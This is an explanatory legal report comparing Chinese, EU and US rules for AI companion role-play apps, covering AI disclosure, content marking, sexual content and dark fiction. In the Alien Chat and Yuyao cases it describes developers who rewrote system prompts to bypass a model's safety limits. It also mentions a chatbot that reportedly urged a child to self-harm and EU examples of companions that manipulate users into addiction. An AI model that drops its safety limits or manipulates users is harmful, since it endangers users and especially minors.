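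There is better evidence that an AI label changes how people receive comfort. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants. People described emotional situations and received AI-generated replies labelled as coming from either a human or an AI. They rated the replies as more empathic and supportive, and had more positive feelings, when they thought a human had written them.

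A regulator could take this as support for reminders, because a label that makes a reply less comforting might also weaken attachment. It could equally mean that reminders take comfort from people who have few other sources of it. The experiments don't settle this, because they compared people who held different beliefs about who wrote the reply, whereas a companion user who sees a reminder usually already knows that the character is an AI.

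Laestadius and Campos-Castillo argue in *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky* (2026) that mandatory reminders could make isolated users feel more alone. They base this on earlier research and did not test the reminders that these laws require. The European Commission raises the problem of "banner blindness", in which people stop noticing a message they see too often, but cites no study for this.

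The evidence supports telling users clearly at the start that the character is an AI, and answering honestly when they sincerely ask, more strongly than it supports frequent reminders. The initial notice and the honest answer correct a false belief when the user has one. A useful trial would randomly assign existing companion users to different reminder schedules for several months, then compare their loneliness, distress and hours of use. It should test break reminders separately, because a prompt to stop for the night could help even someone who has always known that the character is an AI.

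### Marking what the character produces

A notice shown to the user doesn't inform someone who later sees a screenshot, a voice clip or a copied passage. Article 50(2) addresses this by requiring providers to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that software can read. The mark can be a label in the file's metadata or a watermark, which is a pattern hidden in the content itself. The European Commission also requires providers to make a detection method available so that others can check for the mark.

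The marking duty covers the vampire's replies, which are synthetic text, and any portrait or voice the app generates. It doesn't cover a character card written by a person or very short outputs such as single words. Hollowmere can use its model supplier's marking system but remains responsible for whether it works.

Text is the hardest format to mark. Metadata disappears when a user pastes a reply into another app, and rewriting can weaken a watermark in the wording. The Act requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable only as far as this is technically feasible, and the provider can take cost into account. Providers also have some leeway with live content that nobody records, if marking isn't feasible and users know that an AI is producing it. A voice call with the vampire might qualify, but his text replies would not, because Hollowmere stores them.

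The grace period that older systems had for marking ended on 2 December. It never delayed the notice under Article 50(1).

China also requires hidden marks, and it goes further on visible ones. Its labelling measures for AI-generated content, in force since 1 September 2025, require a label that users can see or hear, as well as a hidden label in the file's metadata. For text, the visible label can appear in the passage itself or in the interface around it, so a permanent label beside the chat can meet this requirement without interrupting every reply. Article 18 of the Anthropomorphic AI Measures requires companion providers to follow these labelling rules. The older deep synthesis rules may also apply, and *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (Xie, Ren and Zhou [解, 任, 周], 2026) gives virtual idol apps as an example.

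The EU, by contrast, requires no visible label on an ordinary passage of AI-written fiction. Its separate rule on published text covers only text that informs the public about matters of public interest, and the European Commission gives fantasy novels as an example of text the rule doesn't cover.

### Characters based on real people

Article 50(4) requires deployers to label deep fakes visibly or audibly. A deep fake is AI-generated or manipulated image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. The definition does not cover text, so a character who imitates a famous singer only in writing is not a deep fake, though a photorealistic portrait of the singer or a clone of her voice could be.

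The European Commission interprets "existing" broadly enough to include realistic people who could plausibly exist. A photorealistic selfie from an invented girlfriend might therefore need a label, while a picture of a dragon would not. The vampire is a less clear case, because vampires don't exist but his portrait could pass for a photograph of a real man.

A lighter rule applies when a deep fake is part of an evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work. The deployer must still disclose it, but can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. The Commission's examples include game imagery that simulates real people. If a singer appears in an obviously fictional haunted house, a small but noticeable AI mark on her portrait might be enough. If the app presented her as a real celebrity sending personal messages, or used her to sell concert tickets, the work would no longer be evidently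 fictional and the normal labelling duty would apply.

A writer who earns regular income from characters may have to label their portraits, but a hobbyist does not. Hollowmere would probably be the deployer of portraits it commissions for its own catalogue. In every case, Hollowmere must mark its image generator's output under Article 50(2).

Neither label gives anyone permission to use the singer's face or voice. She may have claims under data protection law, intellectual property law or national rules on personality rights. Article 50(1) has no equivalent of the lighter rule, so the user must still receive a full notice that the singer in the chat is an AI.

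### A set of notices for Hollowmere

Hollowmere can meet most of these duties with four short messages. The app should display them itself, in its ordinary typeface and outside the story, because a model playing a character may reword or omit them.

| When it appears | Text |
|---|---|
| Start of every session | "You are talking to an AI, not a human. This character is artificially generated, and no person is writing its replies. Companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors." |
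| User asks, or seems confused | "The story is paused. You are talking to an AI, not a human. No person is writing these replies. You can go back to the story whenever you like." |
| Long continuous use | "You have been chatting for a long time. Please take a break. This character is artificially generated and not human." |
| Signs of dependence, in China | "An AI writes everything this character tells you. There is no person behind it." |

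The first notice uses plain words for younger users and tells newcomers that the character's author isn't answering. Its last sentence is included because California's SB 243 requires a warning about suitability for minors wherever users can access the platform. A permanent "AI" badge beside the character's name would keep the main point visible without another pop-up. Voice chats need a spoken notice.

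The Chinese app should use a two-hour interval for the timed reminder. Elsewhere Hollowmere could use three hours for adults and one hour for users it knows are minors, which would cover the intervals in New York, California's SB 243 and Washington. Three hours is only a guess at what the EU expects. The company should also show the reminder earlier when a conversation suggests that the user is confused, and should count short pauses as continuous use.

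Developers can keep a vampire character's accent, castle and threats, but they have to remove any instruction in the character card never to admit to being an AI. A tester should then sincerely ask whether the character is an AI after an hour of role play, when the prompt is full of the vampire's claims that he is real.

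## Sexual content in character chats

A few Hollowmere users treat the vampire as a lover, and some of them will try to make the story sexual. If the user and the fictional character are both adults, American law permits this unless the result is obscene, which courts define narrowly. EU countries generally permit it too, if children can't access it. China forbids it, and people who profit from it can go to prison. On 3 December 2026, a Shanghai appeal court upheld such prison sentences for two developers of the companion app Alien Chat.

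### What Chinese law forbids

Article 8 of the Anthropomorphic AI Measures bans providers from generating content that spreads obscenity or pornography. In City-Yuwa's translation, the ban has no exception for adults, private chats or paying subscribers. Latham & Watkins advises providers to check training data, filter output and moderate content to comply.

Criminal punishment comes from an older statute. Article 363 of the *Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China* (China Daily, 2015) makes it a crime to produce, duplicate, publish, sell or disseminate pornographic materials for profit. The basic penalty is up to three years in prison and a fine. Serious cases carry three to ten years, and especially serious ones carry ten years to life.

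A 2004 judicial interpretation, available in English from Stanford's DigiChina project, applies Article 363 to electronic material. For text and pictures, 200 items are enough for a conviction, as are 200 registered members or 10,000 yuan in illegal income. Five times those figures makes a case serious, and 25 times makes it especially serious. Counting items works reasonably well for a website with a fixed stock of files, but a chatbot writes new text for every user, so investigators have to decide what counts as one item.

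Article 367 defines obscene material as material that explicitly depicts sexual acts or graphically promotes pornography. It excludes medical and scientific works, as well as literary and artistic works that contain erotic content but have artistic value. A role-play story could qualify in theory, but a judge would find it much harder to assess the merit of months of improvised messages than that of a novel. Article 8 of the Measures has no artistic exclusion, and its ban on "pornographic" content may cover milder material than the criminal offence does, so a provider could break the Measures without committing the crime.

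### The Alien Chat prosecution

Alien Chat offered young people intimacy and emotional support from AI characters. Its two developers, whom the Chinese press calls by the pseudonyms Wang and Li, started work in May 2023, connected the app to an overseas language model and released it that June. Yangtse Evening Post's *“国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判* (2026) summarises the trial court's findings. The developers attracted users with a ranking of popular characters and rewards for their writers. By April 2024 the app had more than 116,000 registered users, of whom about 24,000 had paid a total of 3.63 million yuan (roughly $520,000). That month, police arrested the two men after users complained, and the service closed.

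Police examiners took a random sample of 150 paying users and examined 12,495 segments of their conversations. They classified 3,618 segments (29%) as obscene, and these came from 141 of the users (94%). The figures cover only paying users, not the roughly 92,000 people who never paid. The number of obscene segments also depends on how the examiners divided the chats, since one long scene could be a single segment or thirty.

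Officials disagreed about which crime this was. Beijing News's *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判* (2026) traces the changes in Wang's case:

| Stage | Offence |
|---|---|
| Police open the case | Illegal use of information networks |
| Police detain Wang | Producing obscene material for profit |
| Prosecutors approve his arrest | Producing and disseminating obscene material for profit; illegal use of information networks |
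| Police transfer the case to prosecutors | Producing obscene material for profit; illegal use of information networks |
| Prosecutors file charges | Disseminating obscene material for profit |
| Trial court convicts, September 2025 | Producing obscene material for profit |
| Appeal court rules, 3 December 2026 | Producing and disseminating obscene material for profit |

The trial court, the Xuhui District People's Court in Shanghai, sentenced one developer to four years in prison and the other to 18 months.

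### Who produces a chat

Unlike the files on an ordinary pornographic website, the text on Alien Chat didn't exist until a user typed a message, and only that user saw the reply. The court therefore had to decide whether the user, the developers or the company that trained the model had produced the text.

The court held the developers responsible, mainly because of the system prompt, the instructions that an app sends to the model with every conversation. *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the developers' prompts allowed explicit sexual content and told the model that morality, ethics and law need not constrain it. The court found that the model would not have kept generating obscene content without the developers' repeated changes to these prompts. *AI software under lens for facilitating porn talk* (Cao, 2026) adds that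 investigators thought the changes were meant to make sexual conversations run more smoothly.

The court also cited the 2023 generative AI measures, under which a provider bears a content producer's responsibility. This argument is weaker than the finding about the prompts, which concerns what the two men did. A rule about who must keep prohibited content off a service doesn't necessarily determine who has committed a crime.

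Their safeguards were also poor. They reviewed the characters' backgrounds but not the users' messages or the model's replies. They also skipped the required security assessment and never filed with the regulator, although the court found they knew about the rules.

Zhou Xiaoyang, Wang's lawyer, disputed most of this. In South China Morning Post's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026), he said Wang had edited the prompt to make the model more intelligent and better at meeting users' emotional needs, and that foreign models of the time tended to produce sexual replies anyway. He also argued that users had led the conversations, that nobody had shared them publicly, and that it was hard to say whom they had harmed. He thought a warning or an order to fix the app would have been enough for a start-up that hadn't built the underlying model.

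Zhou also asked for experiments to check whether the same prompts would necessarily lead to pornographic content. Running the same user messages through the model with and without the developers' changes would show how much of the obscene output those changes caused.

Legal scholars are divided too. Yan Erpeng, a law professor at Hainan University, argued that the developers supplied a tool and at most helped users generate pornography. He questioned punishing them for helping when nobody had charged the users. Zhu Wei of the China University of Political Science and Law replied, in effect, that sexual talk is no longer a private matter once a platform generates it at scale for profit. Yan's objection would be strong if the defendants had sold a general chatbot that users managed to misuse, but it is weaker here because they told the model to ignore its limits.

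The Shanghai First Intermediate People's Court heard the appeal on 14 January 2026, adjourned to consider whether to call technical experts, and sat again on 21 May. Its final judgment in December added dissemination to the conviction and left both sentences unchanged. Article 363 treats the two acts as forms of one offence with one range of penalties, and a Chinese appeal court generally can't increase a sentence when only the defendants have appealed.

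The addition could still matter for other companies. The trial court had accepted that the chats lacked the features of dissemination. The appeal judgment may mean that sending obscene text to paying users one at a time now counts as disseminating it. Or it may rest on something more specific to Alien Chat, such as the rankings and author rewards. News reports on the day of the judgment gave the verdict but not the court's reasons, so it is too early to tell which.

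### A second conviction

A court in Yuyao, in Zhejiang province, reached a similar conclusion about who produces AI output. Legal Daily's *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026) describes how Zheng, a former game-company programmer, and five associates rewrote system prompts to get around a model's built-in safety limits. They also set up character cards that steered users towards sexual chat. Customers paid for the chats and could spend points on explicit images.

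The service launched on an overseas platform in January 2025 and took in about $24,000. It generated more than 370,000 still images and 6,000 animations. Examiners checked 12,500 of the stills and all the animations, and classified more than 9,000 stills and 5,000 animations as obscene. The six defendants received prison sentences ranging from three years and one month to three years and ten months, and none appealed.

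The defendants had also argued that users chose the characters and typed the instructions. The court answered that users acted within a framework the defendants had built, and that the defendants had substantial control over the output. On the problem of counting items, the judge, Zhu Zhanglin, said that courts should distinguish mass production from generation on request, and public distribution from closed chats. She said they should discount the number of items where AI inflates it.

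The sentences suggest that courts already do this. Under the 2004 interpretation, 5,000 obscene pictures would make a case especially serious, which carries a minimum of ten years in prison. The examiners in Yuyao found more than 5,000 in the sample alone. Alien Chat's fees were over 14 times the 250,000 yuan threshold for an especially serious case. Yet nobody in either case received more than four years. Mitigating facts about individual defendants may explain part of the gap.

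Unlike these defendants, Hollowmere's Chinese subsidiary hasn't told its model to ignore any limits. If its filter occasionally misses an explicit reply, the company has a problem under Article 8, but prosecutors would find it much harder to prove criminal intent. Intent would be easier to prove if staff noticed that sexual characters sold subscriptions and then loosened the filter. The subsidiary also has to check both cards and replies. The vampire's card contains nothing sexual, so a reviewer who read only the card would miss what Alien Chat's reviewers missed.

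### The United States: obscenity and material harmful to minors

The First Amendment protects most sexual expression between adults, but it does not protect obscenity. In *Miller v. California* (1973), the Supreme Court set out a test with three parts, and material is obscene only if it meets all of them:

- The average person, applying contemporary community standards, would find that the work as a whole appeals to the prurient interest, meaning a shameful or morbid interest in sex.
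- The work depicts or describes sexual conduct, as state law specifically defines it, in a patently offensive way.
- The work as a whole lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

The Supreme Court held in *Kaplan v. California* (1973) that text can be obscene even without pictures. But prosecutors rarely bring cases over text alone, and the best-known recent ones concern stories about the sexual abuse of children. Erotic chat between an adult and a fictional adult character therefore carries a fairly low risk of prosecution in the US. The risk is even lower for the user than for the company, because *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) protects possession of obscene material at home, and later cases refused to extend that protection to suppliers.

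The *Miller* obscenity test considers a work "as a whole", but it is unclear whether a chatbot's work is a single reply or the whole conversation. A court that looked only at the reply would judge an explicit passage on its own, while one that looked at the whole conversation might find serious literary value in a year of horror fiction around that passage. The Supreme Court has never decided this for text that a machine writes in response to a reader.

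States can restrict minors' access to sexual material that is "harmful to minors" even if it isn't obscene for adults. The Court allowed this in *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), when it upheld the conviction of a shopkeeper who sold a 16-year-old magazines that were legal for adults. State statutes usually adapt the *Miller* test to cover material that appeals to a minor's prurient interest, is patently offensive for minors and lacks serious value for them. The government can't use this standard to limit adults to what is suitable for children, although in 2025 the Court allowed Texas to require age checks on adult sites.

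According to Tobey and colleagues, state companion laws outside New York and Rhode Island generally add a chatbot-specific duty to take "reasonable measures" to keep sexually explicit content from minors. In most of these states, the duty applies when the provider knows or has reason to know that a user is a minor. A typed birth date may not protect Hollowmere if a user who claims to be 25 keeps telling the vampire character about tomorrow's school exam.

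California and Washington restrict different sexual content for minors, which affects product design. California's SB 243 requires reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from producing sexually explicit visual material for a known minor, or from directly telling the minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct. A text-only explicit story does not clearly fall under either category. Washington's law is broader and also covers suggestive dialogue with minors.

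Connecticut's law bars companies from offering a companion chatbot to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions. Under a "reasonable measures" rule, a company can defend itself by showing that it had a good filter, even if the filter sometimes failed. That defence is harder in Connecticut because a known weakness in the filter makes a failure foreseeable. Georgia requires providers to use commercially reasonable methods to estimate a user's age, but only in proportion to the risk that the user will reach features that may generate sexually explicit content.

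These laws don't restrict adults, and an adult American can legally have a sexual conversation with the vampire in all twelve states, as long as it isn't obscene. Hollowmere can still prohibit such conversations, and the rules of app stores or payment companies may lead it to do so.

### The EU: national law for adults, shared rules for minors

The EU has no general ban on adult erotica. Each member state decides which erotica is illegal and how providers must keep legal erotica from children. Germany, for example, requires providers of online pornography to ensure that only adults can access it. A character that is legal for adults in every member state may therefore need different access controls in different countries.

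Two EU laws set minimum protections for minors, but neither fits private text chats very well. Article 28 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms that minors can use to take appropriate and proportionate measures to protect their privacy, safety and security. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on the article recommend age verification for pornographic content. That recommendation is more clearly relevant to Hollowmere's public catalogue, where a child could come across a sexual character's picture and description, than to its private chats.

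The Audiovisual Media Services Directive requires the strictest measures for the most harmful content, including pornography, on television, on-demand services and video-sharing platforms. The directive could cover a company that lets users publish videos of their characters, but it would not cover a text-only chat.

No EU-wide rule expressly covers a chatbot that sends a sexually explicit written reply to a 15-year-old, so such cases fall under national youth protection and criminal law. Hollowmere offers one app throughout the EU and has minors among its users, so it would be unwise to rely on the law of the most lenient country. Separating adult content from general content would be simpler.

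### Sexual images of real people

The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act that the EU adopted in 2026, added two kinds of AI system to the Act's prohibited practices. The first is systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The second is systems that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's consent. Companies had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

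The ban applies to systems made for this purpose, such as "nudifier" apps that undress people in photographs. It also applies to systems whose providers put them on the market without reasonable safety measures against such output, and to deployers who use a system to create it. The second category matters most to a role-play app. Even if Hollowmere doesn't intend to produce sexual images of a famous singer, the ban applies if its image generator will make them for anyone who uploads her photograph.

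The ban covers images, video and audio. It doesn't cover a written sexual scene about the singer, though her personality rights still apply. It also doesn't cover an explicit picture of an invented adult, as long as the picture doesn't resemble an identifiable person.

In the United States, the federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of a person without consent, including realistic AI-made ones. Since May 2026, platforms that host user content must also remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act punishes publication and certain threats to publish, whereas the EU ban can apply as soon as someone offers an unsafe generator. China prohibits the images as obscene or pornographic whether or not the person consents.

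### Sexual depictions of minors

All three systems absolutely prohibit sexual images of real children, and consent, artistic purpose and private use make no difference for a provider. The prohibition includes an image that someone has made by altering an ordinary photograph of an identifiable child. The law on invented children is less uniform:

| Depiction of a fictional minor | China | EU | United States |
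|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic AI image | Prohibited; a crime if obscene and made or distributed for profit | Criminal under EU rules, with a narrow option for states to exempt private use | A federal crime if obscene |
| Drawing or cartoon | Same | Depends on how realistic it is and on national law | A federal crime if obscene |
| Written text | Same | Depends on national law | Can be a crime if obscene |

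China bans the same sexual content about adults, so it doesn't need a separate rule on fictional children. But it does punish material about children more readily. According to China Justice Observer, a later judicial interpretation halves the usual conviction thresholds for obscene electronic material involving children under 14, from 200 pictures or texts to 100.

The EU's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse covers realistic images of a child in sexually explicit conduct, even if the child doesn't exist. It also covers visual material of a person who appears to be a child. It does not cover text, but member states can go further, and Germany punishes the distribution of purely fictional written material. The University of Passau's *Who bears responsibility for AI-generated child pornography?* reports that under German law, prosecutors can also pursue technology companies that tolerate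 the use of their AI to make abuse material. A research team led by the computer scientist Steffen Herbold reached this conclusion after users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised deepfakes, some of which showed minors.

The First Amendment makes American law more complicated. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on virtual child pornography, partly because no real child was involved in making it. Congress responded in 2003 with a law against obscene visual depictions of minors, including drawings and cartoons, even if the minor does not exist. Part of that law also covers certain graphic images that lack serious value, without requiring the full *Miller* test for obscenity.

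The 2003 law applies only to images, but ordinary obscenity law applies to words too. In *United States v. Arthur* (2022), a federal appeals court upheld most of the convictions of a man who ran a subscription website with written stories about the sexual abuse of children. The precedent is a concern for any company that charges for user-written fiction without checking it.

A role-play company should therefore treat sexual content about minors as forbidden everywhere, in text as well as images, even though an American prosecutor would have to prove that a particular story was obscene. Giving the character's age as 18 in a character card does not guarantee that the content is legal, because several of these rules depend on how old the person appears to be. Hollowmere's filter must check the card, any image and the earlier conversation together, since a character's age may have been mentioned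 only once, weeks earlier.

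## Violence, self-harm and other dark themes in fiction

Hollowmere's vampire spends most of his time killing people, so his story is dark even without sexual content. American law protects nearly all fiction of this kind, even for minors. The EU's AI Act doesn't restrict any theme, but it bans AI systems that manipulate people into serious harm. Some member states also punish the most extreme depictions of cruelty. China's position is the least clear, because its rules ban several kinds of dark content without defining them and make no exception for fiction.

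### China: bans with no exception for fiction

Article 8 of the Anthropomorphic AI Measures lists content that providers must not generate. In City-Yuwa's translation, the first item includes content that spreads violence, instigates crime, insults others or promotes "historical nihilism", an official term for accounts of the past that deny or belittle the Communist Party's version. The second covers content that harms users' physical health, such as by encouraging, glorifying or hinting at suicide or self-harm. It also covers verbal abuse that harms their dignity or mental health.

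A fictional killer who describes a murder isn't necessarily instigating one, but it is less clear whether he "spreads" violence. China's publishing regulations ban violent content in very similar words, yet Chinese publishers release plenty of crime fiction. Zi Jinchen's novel *Bad Kids*, in which a man murders his wife's parents, became a hit streaming series in 2020. In practice, then, the wording can't forbid every fictional murder. This offers Hollowmere only limited reassurance, because an editor reads a novel before it goes on sale, while nobody reads the vampire's replies before the user does.

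The wording on suicide is broader because it covers hinting at suicide, which a story can do without recommending it. The December 2025 draft, which *价值嵌入与程序防御* (Xin 辛艳艳, 2026) compares with American law, prohibited harming users with such content. The final text prohibits generating the content but still mentions harm to the user. A provider could therefore argue that a tragic death in a story is lawful if it hurts no reader. That defence would be risky because the provider would have to address the reader's state of mind, while the regulator could rely on the text alone.

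China's ban on historical nihilism mainly affects stories set in the country's real past. It could apply to a user-written Red Army veteran who admits that he deserted and mocks his dead comrades, but not to a vampire in an invented town. Insulting the country's heroes and martyrs has been a separate crime since 2021.

The 2023 generative AI measures give precedence to separate rules on artistic creation, but those rules contain their own bans, and the Anthropomorphic AI Measures have no similar clause. At most, the 2023 clause supports an argument that officials should judge a story made with AI by the standards they apply to other stories.

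### How Chinese regulators and platforms apply the bans

Enforcement has mostly concerned sexual content and minors. Southern Metropolis Daily's *AI情感陪伴新规施行在即* (2026) reports that the Cyberspace Administration of China began a campaign on AI applications in April that also targeted violent content. The same newspaper's *拟人化互动服务之变* (2026) reports that on 20 July, five days after the Measures took effect, the regulator publicised a campaign against AI software that creates characters with "bad personas" and produces suggestive or vulgar content. Neither article describes a penalty for non-sexual fiction written for adults.

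Platforms have gone further than that record would require. The role-play app Zhumengdao announced in July that it would review characters' names, personas, portraits and tags, as well as chat scenes and derivative works, and recheck older material in batches. *南都AI伴侣乱象调查续* (2026), also from Southern Metropolis Daily, reports that the app was looking for vulgar and pornographic content, as well as hidden "bad subculture".

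Horror could easily fall under that last label. *别让恐怖游戏“抓住”未成年人* (2025), an article in a regional evening newspaper, treats two kinds of horror puzzle popular with teenagers as a dangerous subculture: sinister lists of rules, and games in which players work out the story behind a strange death. The article warns that these games can lead to school violence and even deaths, but the expert it quotes, Wang Daoyang, an education professor at Hangzhou Normal University, said that family problems were the main cause in such deaths. The article is still useful evidence of how a cautious moderator might see a vampire who hunts villagers.

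Tencent's Yuanbao shut down its character agents in June, and ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen announced that they would shut down theirs on 15 July. Xiangliu, a popular figure from the fantasy romance *Lost You Forever*, was among the characters that disappeared from Yuanbao. A content-safety specialist told Southern Metropolis Daily that the companies had not finished the safety assessments that the new rules require. Zhang Linghan, who heads an AI law institute at China University of Political Science and Law, told the newspaper that platforms had too many user-made agents to check one by one.

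Character fiction may still be legal despite these closures. Doubao directed its users to Maoxiang, a role-play app from the same company. Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, said in *AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线* (Science and Technology Daily, 2026) that role-play agents would face stricter compliance requirements, which implies that companies can keep offering them.

The line between strict and forbidden remains vague. Zhang complained that nobody has set measurable thresholds for when a platform must step in over induced addiction or a user's emotional state. Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, said in National Business Daily's *AI拟人化新规正式落地，智能体告别“野蛮生长”* (2026) that the conversations are very hard to supervise because they are private and one-to-one. Officials will probably see the public character cards first and learn about the chats from complaints.

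Xin offers a reason why the Measures do not mention fiction. She argues that China regulates artificial intimacy by building social values into the product and treating users as vulnerable members of families and communities. Under this approach, a conversation's effect on the user matters more than its merit as a story. She says the New York and California laws leave adults to decide for themselves and intervene mainly in extreme cases such as suicide.

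### China's additional list for minors

The fourth item of Article 8 applies only to minors. Providers must not generate content for them that may affect their physical or mental health, for instance by leading them to imitate unsafe behaviour, causing extreme emotions or encouraging bad habits. The word "may" makes this much stricter than the items for adults, since a regulator doesn't have to show that anyone was harmed.

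A separate set of Chinese rules, issued by eight government departments and in force since 1 March 2026, gives some idea of what counts as online content harmful to minors. Xinhua's *China issues new rules classifying online content harmful to minors* (2026) lists four categories: content that may lead minors to imitate harmful behaviour, content that may damage their values, improper use of their images and improper use of their personal information. Digital Policy Alert's *China*, a more detailed summary, mentions high-risk imitation, cyberbullying and "extreme emotional stimulation", and explains that the rules concern lawful content, so they can cover a story that is legal for adults.

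Anyone who publishes listed content must show a prominent warning before it, and platforms must keep it off home pages, pop-ups and similar positions. According to Chen's *The CAC Introduces New Online Safety Rules For The Protection Of Minors*, generative AI providers must take technical measures to keep minors from seeing it. Digital Policy Alert describes this duty as protecting "users" in general. Chen's version is more plausible, because a warning would have little purpose if adults could never see the content.

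For Hollowmere, the vampire's long descriptions of wounds probably count as extreme emotional stimulation. The Chinese subsidiary should keep him away from known minors, show a warning before his card and take him off the home page, however popular he is. The rules are settled, but applying them to a written horror story is an inference.

Regulators are more concerned about chatbots endangering users than about frightening stories. National Business Daily describes a case from June 2025 in which a chatbot sent sexual messages to a ten-year-old girl who had told it her age, and encouraged her to cut her wrists.

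### The United States: why violence differs from sex

The Supreme Court lets states keep some sexual material from minors even when adults may have it. California tried to extend that approach to violence with a law that barred shops from selling or renting some violent video games to anyone under 18. The law covered games in which players could kill, maim, dismember or sexually assault a human figure, if the game also appealed to a morbid interest, offended community standards on what suits minors and lacked serious value for them. The Court struck it down by seven votes to two in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011).

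Justice Antonin Scalia's majority opinion found no American tradition of keeping violent stories from children. He cited the Grimms' tales, in which Snow White's stepmother has to dance in red-hot slippers until she dies. California argued that games are different because the player takes part. Scalia answered that readers had been choosing what happens next in adventure books for decades, and that all good literature draws its readers in.

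Since violent games were protected speech, the state needed a compelling reason and a narrowly drawn law. Its research did not meet that standard because it showed only a correlation between the games and small effects on aggression, not that the games caused harm. The effects were about the same size as those of cartoons, which the law did not restrict, so it was hard to believe that the state was really addressing the problem it described.

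A role-play chat resembles an adventure book in which the reader can choose anything, so *Brown* is a strong precedent for Hollowmere, but it has two weak points. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts, voted against the law only because it was too vague, and he warned against assuming that new interactive media affect people as books do. That warning applies more strongly to a character who remembers the user and improvises for him alone than to any game of 2011. *Brown* also concerned works that people had made, and courts are still deciding whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. The Court's 2025 decision on age checks for adult sites doesn't help the states here, because it concerned sexual material that minors have no right to see.

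Some speech loses protection whatever its genre, though the limits are narrow:

- Incitement must be directed at producing imminent lawless action and be likely to produce it, under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). A vampire who praises murder in a snowbound town does neither.
- A true threat is a serious expression of intent to commit violence. Since *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), prosecutors must also show that the speaker at least consciously disregarded the risk that others would take it that way.
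- Speech integral to a crime includes soliciting a killing or helping someone carry one out.

The last limit is the most relevant to crime fiction. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court allowed the families of three murder victims to sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to help criminals. A novelist has no such intent, but a character's accurate, step-by-step advice to a user for a real killing serves little storytelling purpose.

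### What the state companion laws add

The twelve state companion laws do not restrict most dark fiction. Their crisis protocols respond to what the user writes, and Tobey and colleagues found that several also cover violence to others, eating disorders or severe emotional crises. A user who plays a murderer may therefore trigger a protocol by mistake, although the laws still allow the AI's character to describe a murder.

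California's SB 243 requires operators to maintain a protocol to prevent their systems from producing "suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content" for users. Among other measures, the protocol must refer users who express such thoughts to a crisis service. Read literally, the rule also covers a fictional character who talks about ending her own life. A narrower reading would limit it to content that could endanger the user, which fits the law's purpose better and avoids a conflict with the First Amendment. No court has decided which reading is correct.

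The law has no general exemption for fiction. Its exclusion for video game characters doesn't cover characters that can discuss self-harm. None of the exceptions that Tobey and colleagues describe in the other states' laws is specifically for storytelling.

Connecticut's foreseeability test creates a different problem for stories offered to minors. Tobey and colleagues note that its list of harmful interactions is longer than other states' and includes offering mental health services, with tightly defined exceptions. A village doctor who counsels a grieving teenager inside the story could therefore raise a harder question than a vampire character would.

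### The EU: no banned themes, but a ban on harmful manipulation

Article 50 of the AI Act specifies what Hollowmere must tell users but does not restrict the plot. The relevant limits are in Article 5, which has prohibited certain AI practices since February 2025. Two of these prohibitions could apply to an AI companion.

The first concerns manipulation, and all of its conditions must be met. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. These must aim to materially distort someone's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The person must make a decision they would not otherwise have made, and this must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to cause it.

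The second ban prohibits exploiting people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if this materially distorts behaviour and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It applies even if no manipulative technique is used. Loneliness is not on the list, so a lonely adult with no listed vulnerability would have to rely on the first ban.

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices apply this reasoning to companions. They give the example of an app that uses human-like features and emotional cues to make users attached to it, encourages addiction-like behaviour and may contribute to suicidal acts or violence against others. A companion that is human-like and engaging falls outside the ban if it doesn't manipulate people or cause them significant harm. The guidelines also note that a system can learn manipulative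 behaviour in training, so a company can't use lack of intent as a defence.

Dark subject matter is neither necessary nor sufficient for a breach. A vampire character can describe many murders without distorting anyone's decisions, while a cheerful character who persuades a depressed user to stop taking medication could meet every condition for a breach. The difficult cases combine a dark story with a real relationship, as when the vampire tells a user who has talked to him every night for months that they should die together.

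National law covers some of what the Act leaves out. Germany's criminal code prohibits distributing content that depicts cruel violence in a way that glorifies or trivialises it, or that violates human dignity. The provision includes violence against "human-like beings", so it still applies if the victims are vampires. It targets extreme content, and ordinary horror is widely available in Germany. France makes it a crime to distribute violent messages where minors are likely to see them, and separately punishes provoking someone to suicide if a suicide or an attempt follows.

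EU platform law matters mainly for the public catalogue. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to deal with content that is illegal under EU or national law, and its duty to protect minors can cover a gruesome portrait or description. When Hollowmere restricts what users upload, it must have due regard to their freedom of expression. The EU's 2021 regulation on terrorist content online has an explicit exception for material published for artistic purposes, which China's Measures lack. A public character card for a fictional bomber could fall under this exception if the fiction is genuine.

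### Three scenes from Hollowmere

In the first scene, the vampire tells the user how he killed the town's miller. In the second, a widow who has lost her children says life has nothing left for her and she intends to walk out onto the thin ice. In the third, the vampire insults the user. In the table, "settled" means a statute or court ruling resolves the point, and "inferred" means the answer comes from applying existing rules to facts that no court or regulator has yet addressed.

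| Scene | User | China | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murder told by the killer | Adult | Inferred: allowed if he neither celebrates nor teaches killing | Settled: no EU ban on the theme; national law may reach extreme cruelty | Settled for human-written fiction: protected |
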